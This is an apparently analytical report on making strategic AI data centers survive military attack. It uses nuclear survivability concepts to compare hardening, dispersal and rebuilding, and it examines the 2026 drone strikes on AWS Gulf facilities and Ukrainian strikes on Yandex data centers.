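# Hardening, Dispersal, Mobility and Rebuilding as Ways to Protect Strategic AI Compute

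## AI compute as a target, and the vocabulary of survivability

AI data centers are buildings full of specialized chips on which companies train AI models and then run them for users, which is called inference. The largest form campuses, sites where one or more buildings share power, cooling and network links. Strategic compute is computing capacity whose loss would matter to a state's security or its standing against rivals. A state whose strategic compute sits on a few campuses faces the problem of stopping an enemy from destroying a few very valuable targets in one attack. American nuclear planners took up the same problem in the 1950s. Their options were to fortify the targets, spread them out, move them around or prepare to replace them.

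An Iranian drone strike has already hit an Amazon Web Services data center, and Iran's military has publicly threatened OpenAI's Stargate UAE, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of where companies build data centers and why.

### From the chip to the substation

The chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), mostly from Nvidia, or custom designs such as Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. Technicians mount them in racks, which are cabinets a little over two meters tall. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by the research institute Epoch AI, describes Nvidia's standard rack, which holds 72 GPUs, takes up about half a square meter of floor and draws more than 100 kilowatts. A rack in an ordinary data center commonly draws 10 kilowatts.

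Chips are crowded together because those working on the same model exchange data constantly, and longer cables slow them down. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) explains that the company gave its Fairwater data centers two stories so that racks could sit above one another as well as side by side, which shortens the cables connecting every GPU in the building to every other. The two-story design also concentrates more value in a single building.

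All that power turns into heat. In most modern AI data centers, a liquid coolant runs through metal plates fixed to the chips and passes its heat to water, which carries it to chillers or cooling towers. These release the heat into the air, so they have to stand outdoors, around the building or on its roof. Power comes from the grid through a substation, from gas turbines on or near the site, or from both, with rows of diesel generators as backup. Equipment that a campus depends on can be well outside its fence. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the company now called SpaceXAI put gas turbines for its Memphis campus across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval. Fiber-optic cables carry data in and out, and Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a dedicated fiber network that connects distant campuses.

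The usual measure of a data center's size is IT power, the electrical capacity of the computing hardware alone; a whole facility needs 20 to 50 percent more. At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI's *data centers* ranked these five sites as the largest. The last column gives the equivalent of each site's chips in Nvidia H100 GPUs.

| Campus | Chip owner | IT power (MW) | Compute (thousand H100-equivalents) |
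|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769 |

For scale, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. The figures in that ranking are estimates, and about a fifth of them are probably off by more than a factor of 1.4. They also go out of date quickly, since the single-site power record has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

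Even allowing for large errors in these estimates, AI compute is highly concentrated. The five campuses total about 4.4 gigawatts, or 28 percent of the 15.7 gigawatts at all 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks. Those 99 sites hold perhaps 45 percent of the world's AI compute, so the five campuses' global share is smaller. Phillips-Robins and colleagues write that every major publicly reported AI data center in Europe combined appears to hold less computing power than New Carlisle alone.

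Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* counts 18 operating buildings at the site in October 2026 and estimates the capital cost at $39.3 billion, rising to $72.9 billion when the next 14 buildings open in 2028. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses a general rule of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion buys servers and networks and $12 billion buys land, buildings and utility works. About two thirds of the money therefore goes to equipment inside the halls. The cooling units and the substation cost much less, but the halls are useless without them, and an attacker may care more about that than about the price.

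### Why nuclear planners cared about survivability

Survivability is how much of a capability remains usable after an attack, and for how long. The classic argument for its importance is *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) by Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, which did much of the US Air Force's strategic thinking. Wohlstetter disputed the belief, common among statesmen and commentators of all political views, that once both superpowers had nuclear weapons, neither could sanely attack the other and the balance would maintain itself. *Foreign Affairs* published the essay in 1959, and it established his reputation.

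He argued that people should count the weapons that would survive an enemy's first strike rather than the weapons a country starts with, because a force deters only if it can strike back. He considered a journalist's claim that ten American bombers with hydrogen bombs would deter a Soviet Union armed with ten thousand missiles. Even if the bombers stood at ten separate places, in shelters that could withstand a bomb anywhere outside its crater, he wrote, each could expect so heavy an attack that its chance of surviving would be about one in a million, which is too low to deter anyone.

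A vulnerable force can also make war more likely. Wohlstetter treated deterrence as an enemy leader's comparison between the risk of attacking and the risk of holding back. In a bad crisis, holding back may look very dangerous, for example if he is losing a war on his periphery or fears that the other side is about to attack him. Striking first then becomes the smaller risk if he can destroy the opposing force on the ground, but not if enough of it would survive to devastate his country.

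This reasoning became American policy. Medalia (1981), in *Assessing the Options for Preserving ICBM Survivability*, a report for Congress on intercontinental ballistic missiles, records that the United States built its forces to absorb an attack and still retaliate effectively. Some people at the time thought the danger to the missiles was only theoretical. A first strike would have needed thousands of warheads to arrive on a precise schedule, over a polar route neither side had flown, and nobody could rehearse it. Medalia reports the counterargument that deterrence depended on what Soviet leaders believed they could destroy, whether or not they were right. That seems correct, and it applies to any target whose owner hopes an attack would be too complicated to try.

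Surviving a first strike was only one of the tests Wohlstetter set for a retaliatory force. The force had to be affordable and safe to operate in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defenses there and destroy its targets. It had to pass every test. Submarines, for instance, did very well on survival but had severe problems receiving orders.

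### The strategies, and two ways to score them

Hardening uses burial, concrete or blast protection to help a target resist weapon effects. Medalia's worked example is a missile silo that can withstand 2,000 pounds per square inch of blast pressure. How well this protects the silo depends heavily on the attacker's accuracy, which engineers express as circular error probable, the radius of the circle within which half the warheads fall. For a data center, hardening could mean blast walls and a reinforced roof. Phillips-Robins and colleagues include fortification among the costs that the 2026 war could add to projects in the Gulf.

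Dispersal means dividing a capability among many separate fixed sites. The Air Force could spread Minuteman missiles widely because they were small and solid-fueled. Microsoft's Wisconsin and Atlanta campuses, which are linked by fiber, are a loose data center example. Microsoft presents the link as a way to make several sites work as one, so any protection against attack is a by-product. If a single training run needs both sites, losing either can halt it.

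Mobility means moving a capability so that an attacker does not know where to aim. The standard example is the American Polaris missile submarine. The equivalent for AI compute would be a data center aboard a ship at sea.

Concealment hides where a target is, or which of several places holds it. President Carter's plan for the MX missile, for example, would have hidden 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters. Large data centers are hard to hide because their cooling units, generators and substations show up in satellite pictures. Amazon's standard building is the least conspicuous, with no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch AI's researchers still identified a new Amazon site in Mississippi, because its buildings looked like the ones they already knew in Indiana.

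Active defense means shooting down incoming weapons. Medalia discusses using antiballistic missiles to guard the MX, and air-defense batteries could similarly protect a compute campus from drones and cruise missiles.

Rapid rebuild restores a lost capability from surviving equipment, reserves and new production. Its missile example is the weakest of the six, because a nuclear exchange would probably be over before any factory delivered a replacement. The closest equivalent is a stock of spare missiles for surviving launchers. Rapid rebuild applies better to data centers. The typical American project takes about 24 months from approval to running chips, by the Carnegie estimate, but *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) cites a 140 MW site that xAI (now SpaceXAI) brought online in 122 days.

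Wohlstetter did not think dispersal, shelter or mobility would be enough alone, so he wanted a combination. To compare combinations, planners need a way to score them, and they mainly use two terms.

An aim point is one place that an attacker must hit separately. Whether two buildings make one aim point or two depends on the weapon. Wohlstetter observed that separate targets need only a gap between them wider than the lethal diameter of the enemy's bomb. The 18 buildings at New Carlisle could well be a single aim point for a large nuclear weapon. For a drone with a small warhead, each hall is at least one aim point and possibly several. But if all the halls depend on one substation, the attacker can aim at the substation instead.

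The cost-exchange ratio is the attacker's cost of destroying one more unit divided by the defender's cost of adding one. Below 1, the attacker wins the spending race. Wohlstetter's case was a squadron of heavy bombers that cost about $500 million over five years, along with its tankers and other support. One Soviet missile costing about $16 million might destroy it:

$$\frac{16}{500} \approx 0.03$$

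After allowing for missiles that fail or miss, he put the attacker's advantage at about ten to one, or a ratio of 0.1. His main objection to dispersal as a sole defense was that an extra base cost far more than the extra weapon needed to destroy it, and each base still left a great deal of value "at a single target point."

The same calculation gives a rough but useful estimate for New Carlisle, where buildings cost an average of about $2.2 billion, including chips. An attacker could spend about $220 million, enough to buy many drones, on destroying each building and still achieve Wohlstetter's ten-to-one ratio. This estimate overstates the attacker's advantage if a strike damages part of a hall but leaves most of the chips usable, and understates it if a cheap strike on the power supply stops the whole campus.

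### Surviving once and running for months

The comparison with missiles is weaker here. A missile in a silo has to survive the minutes between the attack and its own launch, and then work once. After that, the silo no longer matters. A missile submarine must stay hidden for weeks, but it carries its own reactor, and its missiles sit idle until the order comes.

A data center has value only while it runs. A large training run can take months, and inference is continuous. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100 MW facility with recent Nvidia chips earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, so a month offline would lose roughly that much revenue, on top of the cost of repairs. To operate, the campus must draw power on the scale of a city, remove the same amount of heat and stay connected to its networks. Protecting the chips in a bunker therefore achieves little if an attack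 destroys the chillers outside.

The diesel generators at a large campus are meant to cover only short interruptions. Epoch AI calculates that gigawatt-scale generators could reach American pollution limits within a few hours of running. A government at war could waive those limits, but the campus would still need fuel deliveries. Epoch AI also finds that backup capacity at the largest new sites is increasingly well below peak demand.

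Time also helps the defender. A missile destroyed in its silo is lost for the rest of the war, but a data center can lose a quarter of its halls and keep working, or be out of service for three weeks and then recover. The attacker can also return and strike the repairs. The relevant measure for compute is therefore how much capacity stays in operation over weeks and months of damage and repair, not how much is left standing after the first attack.

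Compute also differs from bombers and missiles in that it is not a nuclear power's retaliatory force. If an enemy destroyed every AI campus in the United States, Washington could still retaliate with the missiles on its submarines at sea. Destroying compute therefore doesn't disarm the victim in the way that Wohlstetter feared a strike on the bomber bases would. Protecting data centers can deter an attack by making it look pointless, but the threat of punishment has to come from other forces. The attacker's motive is likely to differ as well. He may want to slow a rival's progress in AI, and the proposal known as mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) would make that kind of sabotage a standing threat.

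The separation between compute and the nuclear balance may not last. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point considers whether very advanced AI could find submarines from faint traces such as small temperature changes in the water, which would undermine the most survivable part of a nuclear force. The article argues that AI will probably help the side that hides as well as the side that searches, and that either side is unlikely to hold a decisive lead for long. But a government that feared for its submarines would have a military reason to attack a rival's data centers, apart from commerce or prestige.

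## What has to survive: weights, training runs or national capacity

An attack on a data center can destroy a trained model, an unfinished training run, or part of a country's capacity to train and run models. These losses differ greatly in scale. A model fits on a disk drive, while a large country's stock of AI chips costs hundreds of billions of dollars. A government paying for protection has to decide which loss it most wants to avoid.

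### Weights

A trained model consists of its weights, also called parameters, and a modest amount of software to run them. The size of the file is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes that each one takes up. For a trillion parameters at two bytes each:

$$10^{12} \times 2\ \text{bytes} = 2\ \text{terabytes}$$

A drive that can hold this file costs a few hundred dollars at most, and a 10-gigabit connection can copy it in about 27 minutes. By comparison, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on compute for the final training runs of its released models.

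Two bytes per parameter is on the generous side. Kimi K2, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI has published, has a trillion parameters and takes up 958.52 gigabytes, according to the software developer Willison (2025) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*. Its successor K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but takes up only 1.56 terabytes, as Willison (2026) reports in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, because Moonshot trained it to work with 4-bit (half-byte) weights, which NVIDIA lists in its description of the model.

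To destroy a model, an attacker has to destroy every copy of its weights. A strike on one building won't do that unless the owner has been careless, since a company that serves a model from several sites already keeps the weights at each one. An attacker can't destroy a published model at all. K3, for example, was already available from seven providers when Willison wrote about its release.

*Gathering Clouds* (Herzinger, 2026) describes how Ukraine put data and critical military applications on cloud servers abroad, beyond the reach of Russian missiles. Herzinger also cites South Korea, where government systems were concentrated and data center fires in 2022 and 2025 disrupted hundreds of government services. He works for Microsoft, which sells the kind of distributed storage he recommends, but the fires support his recommendation regardless of his employer.

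Each copy also increases the risk of theft, so a company may prefer to keep its weights on a few secured servers, an option RAND notes, and accept a slightly higher risk of losing them.

A state that lost every copy of its best model could still fall back on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the best of these four months behind the best closed models. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. The leading open model in cyber capabilities comes from Z.ai, a Chinese company, so the Pentagon might not want it as a reserve.

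Recovery takes hours if suitable chips are available elsewhere. Twenty-five H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, can just hold the 2-terabyte model and fit in one cabinet. One cabinet can serve only a small number of users, so although the model survives easily, the number of people who can use it depends on how many chips survive.

### A training run in progress

Developers protect a training run by saving checkpoints. A checkpoint is several times larger than the weights alone, because it also holds the running averages that the training algorithm keeps for each parameter. When something fails, the run goes back to the last checkpoint and repeats the work since then. *GoCkpt* (2025), a paper on faster checkpointing, gives the components of the average loss:

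$$\text{time lost per failure} = \frac{N\,T_{\text{step}}}{2} + T_{\text{load}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of training steps between checkpoints, $T_{\text{step}}$ is the time per step, and $T_{\text{load}}$ is the time to load the checkpoint. The formula divides by two because a failure comes, on average, halfway between checkpoints.

Large clusters break down so often that developers get constant practice at recovering from failures. *FFTrainer* (2025) puts the chance of a breakdown within three hours at 91 percent for a cluster of tens of thousands of GPUs, counting GPU failures alone. Meta recorded 419 failures while training its Llama 3 405B model on about 16,000 GPUs. According to *Checkmate* (2025), if Meta had saved a checkpoint every 30 minutes, each failure would have wasted 4,096 GPU-hours, or 15 minutes of the whole cluster's time. The paper estimates that repeating all the lost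 work would have cost up to $15 million, or about $36,000 per failure.

Smaller clusters show a similar pattern. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) measured 23 abnormal stops in a run on 504 GPUs and found that each lost 0.98 hours of training on average. Some failures lost two to three hours because they came late in the interval between checkpoints. The developers could have reduced these losses, since in two phases of training they saved checkpoints about a third as often as the theoretical optimum.

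Restarting a training run is also fairly quick if the machines are available. The slow part, according to *FFTrainer*, is reconnecting the GPUs, which can take 1,000 seconds for 2,048 GPUs. Each process can then load its part of the checkpoint in tens of seconds.

Unlike an ordinary failure, a bomb may destroy the storage system along with the chips, leaving only the checkpoints already copied to another site. This is easy to fix by sending out a copy every day. The developer would then lose half a day of training on average, which hardly matters in a run lasting months.

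The second difference is much harder to deal with, because the cluster itself may be gone. A checkpoint records how far the training has got, and the remaining computation still has to happen somewhere. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, a paper from the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories, give a median training time of 1,572 hours, or about 65 days, for 13 notable models of 2025. Suppose a strike destroys the cluster halfway through such a run, and the developer's only other cluster is a tenth of the size. The remaining 786 hours of work become:

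$$786 \times 10 = 7{,}860\ \text{hours} \approx 11\ \text{months}$$

A checkpoint is worth little without a comparable cluster. The small cluster may not have enough memory to hold the training state. If it does, the developer finishes the model almost a year late, after competitors have moved on to newer models. The unfinished model in the checkpoint will run, but it may well be worse than the developer's last release.

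A full duplicate cluster would solve the problem, but it would be very expensive. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Georgia has a capital cost of $13.8 billion, according to the early-2026 figures that Clancy and Naugle use. No company would leave that much equipment idle, so the realistic spare is a cluster that normally does other work.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, mention moving training to other facilities as one reason an attack on an AI project might fail. Denain and Wu's figures partly support this. OpenAI spent $500 million on final training runs, about 10 percent of its spending on research and development compute. The shares at two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12 and 23 percent. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models, all of which could wait. But a company's research machines may be scattered among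 many small clusters, and a run designed for one tightly connected cluster cannot simply spread across them. Whether several distant sites can share a run is a separate engineering question.

### National capacity

National capacity is the chips, power equipment, sites and staff a country needs to keep training and running models. An attacker can reduce it by hitting many campuses or something that many campuses depend on. It can't be backed up, and recovery takes months or years, depending mostly on the supply of chips and electrical equipment.

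People are the part of a country's AI capacity that a strike on buildings is most likely to spare. RAND points out that knowledge of how to train models efficiently exists in code, documents, messages and people's heads. As this knowledge improved between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. If that pace held, a country that lost half its training compute but none of its researchers could match its earlier results after about eight months with its remaining chips, though its rivals would have improved too.

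Final training runs appear to use a small share of OpenAI's compute. The company used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and split its compute that year roughly evenly between inference and R&D. If final training runs took the same 10 percent of R&D compute as in 2024, they used about 5 percent of the total. At MiniMax's higher share, they would have used 11 percent. These are yearly averages of spending, so a big run could occupy far more of the company's chips for a few weeks.

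Clancy and Naugle put training's recent share of AI data center capacity much higher, at nearly 70 percent, and expect the balance to shift toward inference over the next five to ten years. They take the figure from consulting firms, and it probably includes research experiments. The distinction between experiments and final training runs matters to a defender because a month's interruption would do much less harm to experiments.

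A government could also look beyond the leading developers. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

### A map of the points of attack

Clancy and Naugle's paper tries to show how all these resources fit together and where an adversary could interfere. Its causal loop diagram uses arrows to show how each quantity raises or lowers others. The diagram starts with a single cabinet of chips, which needs electricity and cooling water. Cabinets add up to data centers, and data centers to a national total. New models also need data sets and skilled workers.

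Each resource has its own feedback loop, in which growing demand makes it scarce, the state invests in more of it, and the new supply arrives after a delay that varies by resource. A country with plenty of chips can therefore stall because it has too little electricity or water.

The diagram works equally well as a list of targets, since a rival can try to reduce any resource that a state tries to increase. The rival might bomb the data centers, attack them through their software, or use economic pressure to cut off the supply of chips. Clancy and Naugle also suggest propaganda that feeds local opposition to the power and water projects a campus needs. That would cost very little, and the target country might never be sure a foreign government was involved.

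The model is purely qualitative, so it cannot show which attack would do the most damage, though the delays suggest it would be one on whatever is both scarce and slow to replace. The paper also measures national AI power partly by total computing speed, which ignores how concentrated the compute is. A country with all its compute on one campus would score the same on that measure as a country with equal compute spread across a hundred towns.

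The paper's supplement covers 11 large data centers, ten in the United States and one in China. It starts from Epoch AI's early-2026 estimates, which add up to about 3 million H100-equivalents, 4,685 MW and $143 billion of capital. From these, Clancy and Naugle calculate the water and floor space each site would need. New Carlisle would need about 458,000 liters of cooling water an hour, or more than four Olympic swimming pools a day. All 11 sites together would need about 0.34 square kilometers of floor space, a tenth of the area of Central Park.

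The water and floor figures are rough because they are based on industry averages and a standard H100 cabinet, although the sites use different cooling systems and chips. The inputs are also out of date. They list Colossus 2 at 281,000 H100-equivalents, about a fifth of Epoch AI's late-November estimate.

### Why inference may matter more in a war

During Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 American air campaign against Iran, the armed forces used Palantir's planning software, Maven Smart System, to help strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* reports that Defense Department users consumed 20 billion tokens a day (a token is a word or part of a word that a model reads or writes). A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that use of Maven rose 38 percent month to month on unclassified systems and 89 percent on classified ones.

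A training run of median length would not have finished in those 38 days. Interrupting a training run leaves the armed forces with the models they already have, whereas interrupting inference takes those models away during the fighting. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, has described his alarm at the thought of AI software going down during such a campaign (Ma, 2026, *Data centers could help determine who wins the next war*). He was thinking of a supplier's restrictions rather than a missile, but the effect on users would be much the same.

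The amount of computing involved is small. Twenty billion tokens a day would need fewer than 500 H100s if each token takes 200 billion operations and the chips run at a tenth of their peak speed. That many operations per token is about right for a model that uses 100 billion of its parameters at a time. Even if the estimate is ten times too low, the total is under 5,000 H100s, or about 0.3 percent of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. A government could afford to keep several complete reserves of that size in different places.

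Having enough chips in the country doesn't guarantee that the armed forces can use them. Classified work has to run in facilities cleared for it, and a commercial data center with free capacity may not qualify. DefenseScoop calls compute a major bottleneck in the Pentagon's effort to spread AI through the force. The Army announced unlimited tokens for its staff in May 2026 and had used up the supply by mid-June, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *The Army Is Burning Through Its AI Tokens*. That was a purchasing limit rather than a shortage of chips, but it shows how badly planners can misjudge demand. Civilian users would compete for the same machines, and *The Epoch Brief* found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply.

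Inference is also easier to protect than training, because each request is a small job that another site can take over. In the Gulf, cloud providers kept services going by moving work out of the target area. A country under attack could stop its research and training and use those chips for inference. At a company that splits its compute evenly between inference and other work, as OpenAI does, that would roughly double the capacity available to users.

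This ranking assumes that the war is about something other than AI. If a rival attacks to slow the development of more powerful models, research and training need protection first because they are the targets. Inference still matters in that case, because researchers increasingly rely on AI agents to do their work. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently been doubling roughly every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

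The recovery times below are rough estimates. They assume the loss of one large campus, except in the last row, which assumes the loss of many.

| Asset | Recovery time | Strategy that suits it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hours, if chips are free elsewhere | Dispersal: copies at a few distant, well-guarded sites |
| Training run, with a comparable cluster available | Days to weeks | Dispersal: off-site checkpoints and an agreed right to take over the second cluster |
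| Training run, with no comparable cluster | Months to years | Hardening and active defense of the campus |
| Wartime inference | Minutes to days | Dispersal: small reserves at many sites, including some cleared for classified work |
| National capacity | Months to years | Dispersal of new sites, plus rapid rebuild from stocks of chips and power equipment |

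## What the 2026 strikes on Gulf data centers did

Iran's drone attacks on Amazon data centers in March 2026 can be used to check estimates of how long a damaged site takes to recover. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in late February, Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American bases, including the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain (Markovic 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*). Amazon's cloud-computing division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), rents out computing and storage from data centers in both countries.

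### Which sites Iran hit

Accounts of the first strikes differ. Vogt and Kollars write in a Modern War Institute article that the attacks struck three AWS data centers. *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu*, a Czech report on volny.centrum.cz, relays Business Insider's description of an internal AWS document, which lists one direct hit in Dubai, on building DXB62, and an indirect hit on a second building, DXB61.

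According to the notices that AWS (2026) posted for its customers, which are the best evidence, drones directly struck two facilities in the UAE, and another came down close enough to a facility in Bahrain to damage it. The internal document may reflect an earlier assessment. AWS has not corrected its public account.

The first strike came at about 4:30 p.m. local time on March 1. About 17 hours later, AWS reported trouble at a second group of UAE buildings and, within three minutes, in Bahrain. AWS first mentioned drones on the evening of March 2, U.S. time. Until then, it had described all of these incidents as power problems, apart from one mention of "objects" hitting a data center.

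Kong, a software company that rents data center capacity in Bahrain, recorded reduced service there on March 23 and still had no timeline for restoration on April 2, according to its *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026). In April, AWS lost a second group of buildings in Bahrain, which took its whole operation there offline. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that cruise missiles later hit the Bahrain site and that Iranian state media claimed it had been destroyed. AWS's notices don't mention missiles, so public sources firmly establish which weapons were used only for the March strikes.

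There is less evidence of an attack on Oracle. Vogt and Kollars report that an attack damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai about a month after the first strikes, but don't describe the damage. TechTarget's *Middle East AWS attack highlights data center vulnerabilities* noted in April that only Amazon had reported damage.

Iran also named eighteen technology companies as targets. Vogt and Kollars write that the list came after the Oracle attack and included Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Oracle. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) dates the list to late March and names G42, the Emirati company leading the UAE's largest AI campus, as another target. In October the speaker of Iran's parliament renewed the threat, warning governments and investors in the region not to give land, energy or money to AI companies that helped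 Iran's enemies.

Iran's stated reasons for the strikes had little to do with slowing AI research. TechTarget cites Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Amazon and Google provide cloud services to Israel's government and military. *İran, BAE ve Bahreyn'deki Amazon merkezini vurmuştu*, from the Iranian outlet ABNA, says Iran chose Amazon facilities that supported American military activity. The strikes are therefore weak evidence about whether a state would attack to hold back a rival's AI, the threat MAIM relies on.

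### From a drone to an outage

The explosions themselves seem to have damaged few computers. At DXB62, the internal document listed 14 racks out of service and five more affected, a tiny part of a large data center. The final losses were probably much higher, since AWS eventually gave up on all data stored only in the first group of buildings it lost.

Most of the disruption came from the fire the strike started and the power shutdown that followed. The fire department shut off both the grid supply and the backup generators while it fought the fire, and AWS then had to wait for permission to turn the power back on.

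Water from the fire suppression system caused more damage. It leaked into the building and the cooling failed, according to volny.centrum.cz. In Bahrain, a near miss cut the power. Before restarting anything, AWS had to repair buildings, cooling and electrical systems, and make sure its staff could work there safely.

Customers noticed the outages within minutes. Banks and payment platforms lost service, and TechTarget counted nearly 60 AWS services down. AWS later published a longer list of disrupted UAE services, including Bedrock, which customers use to run AI models, and SageMaker, which they use to train them.

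AWS restored some service without repairing the buildings. Within two days it had changed the storage software so that customers in the UAE could save new files and read them back. Many older files remained unavailable because they were on machines without power. Software changes can route work around failed hardware, but they can't replace the chips or retrieve a file whose only copy is on that hardware.

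### Why the backup buildings failed too

AWS divides each region into availability zones. A zone is one or more data centers with their own power, cooling and network connections. Zones are far enough apart that a fire or grid fault should affect only one. The UAE region has three zones. An application that runs in several zones can keep working if one fails.

The design works very well against accidents. Suppose each zone has a one in a thousand chance of being down on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least two of the three are down together is roughly:

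$$3 \times (0.001)^2 = 3\ \text{in a million}$$

An attacker who hits several zones at once breaks the assumption that zones fail independently. The zones of an AWS region typically lie within about 100 kilometers of one another, according to volny.centrum.cz. That distance offers little protection from drones that have already crossed the Gulf.

AWS designed S3, its main storage service, to survive the total loss of one zone, and S3 ran normally after the first strike. When a second of the UAE region's three zones failed, customers began to see high error rates, so Iran could cripple the region without disabling the third. The relevant number of aim points is how many an attacker must hit before the service fails, which can be smaller than the number of sites.

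The third zone's existing machines kept running, but it didn't take over the work of the other two. For a time customers couldn't start new machines anywhere in the region, and some services in the third zone depended on systems in the other two. By September AWS listed the third zone as affected as well, without giving a cause.

A developer that kept a copy of its model's weights in each of the three UAE zones would have lost access to two of those copies in less than a day.

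### Getting data out of the region

AWS told customers to move to the United States, Europe or Asia. Careem, a regional ride-hailing and delivery company, moved overnight and announced that its services were fully restored the next day, according to volny.centrum.cz. A hosting company whose notice IsDown (2026) republished could only wait for Amazon, because it had kept its backups in the same region as the originals.

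Warning time made a large difference. Customers in Bahrain had about a month between losing the first zone and losing the second, and most of them left in that time. Customers whose data existed only in the first UAE zone had no warning. Both groups could have avoided the loss by making a remote copy in advance.

Data-localization laws require certain information, such as bank or health records, to stay inside a country, so they can make it illegal to keep a copy abroad. In a country as small as Bahrain, a company that follows these laws keeps every copy within range of the same attack.

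These data residency rules probably slowed some customers' moves to other regions in March, but nobody seems to have counted how many. AWS advised customers to choose a new region that met their data residency requirements, so it clearly expected some to face legal limits. Kevin Miller of the software company IFS told TechTarget that moving data was harder in countries with such rules, and he wanted legislation to protect companies that move data out of a damaged site. The article doesn't name a specific law or a customer held back by one.

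### The region after six months

Amazon repeatedly lengthened its estimate of how long recovery would take. It expected hours on March 1, at least a day on March 2, and several months on April 30. On September 15 it acknowledged that some of the data was permanently lost.

| Part of the AWS network | Early March 2026 | September 15, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UAE, first zone lost | Fire, power cut off | Data held only here is unrecoverable |
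| UAE, second zone lost | No power | Recovery work continues |
| UAE, third zone | Running, with some services disrupted | Affected, no cause given |
| Bahrain, whole region | One zone without power | Offline since April; data held only here is unrecoverable |

The dashboard showed no newer notice for either country in mid-November. AWS promised an update on Bahrain in early 2027 and one on the UAE "in the coming months." It also said most customers had restored operations elsewhere, from backups or from data they could still reach.

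ABNA, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that AWS had restored five of more than 130 services in the UAE and five of more than 140 in Bahrain. AWS's own list shows the same five for both countries, and all are worldwide services, such as its website for managing accounts. AWS had not marked any local service as restored. ABNA concludes that over 96 percent of services were not working, but this overstates the outage in the UAE, where AWS said in April that some customers' applications still ran normally.

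Six months is also a poor measure of how long repairs take, because the war continued and Bahrain came under attack again while crews were working. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz made heavy electrical and cooling equipment slower and more expensive to deliver. Amazon may have been reluctant to install costly new machines where they could be attacked, though it has not said so. A country that could stop further attacks would probably recover faster.

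The Gulf's AI plans have continued despite the strikes. EnterpriseAM reported in late October that work on more than $100 billion of large projects had generally continued, although insurance costs had risen sharply. The UAE is considering spreading its planned 5-gigawatt campus across the country and has looked at underground sites. OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of that campus but had not signed a lease by September, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by Tom's Hardware.

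### Strikes on Russian and Ukrainian data centers

Russia and Ukraine began attacking each other's data centers in autumn 2026. Russia hit at least six in Ukraine, according to Infobae's *Ucrania golpeó tres centros de datos de Yandex y desató apagones digitales* (2026), and an attack on September 23 cut off fixed internet service to about 100,000 households around Kyiv.

Ukraine responded in October with drone strikes on three data centers belonging to Yandex, often called Russia's Google. The drones hit the sites in Sasovo on October 8, Kaluga on October 9 and Vladimir on October 11. Attacks followed on the bank Sberbank's data and AI research center on October 14 and on a St. Petersburg site serving the social network VKontakte on October 18, according to *Ukraine tấn công các trung tâm dữ liệu Nga*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Quảng Ninh.

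The Vladimir site draws 40 to 50 megawatts and can hold 2,880 racks. The attack stopped it completely and disrupted more than 80 services, according to The Free Press Journal's *Drones Strike Third Yandex Data Centre, Disrupts 80+ Services Across Russia*. Russia's defense ministry claimed to have shot down 479 drones across 16 regions that night, but enough got through to shut down the site.

Yandex restored most of its important cloud services within days by shifting work to other Russian data centers. But it has only five, and Ukraine had hit three of them in four days. An analyst quoted in *Ukraine hits second major tech site, expanding range of targets inside Russia* (2026) warned that this option would disappear if the attacks continued. According to Infobae, Russian military bloggers complained that the country's 2019 "sovereign internet" law made it difficult for Yandex to build backups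 abroad. Ukraine, by contrast, uses AWS to store more than 15 petabytes of data from over 60 government bodies and other organizations.

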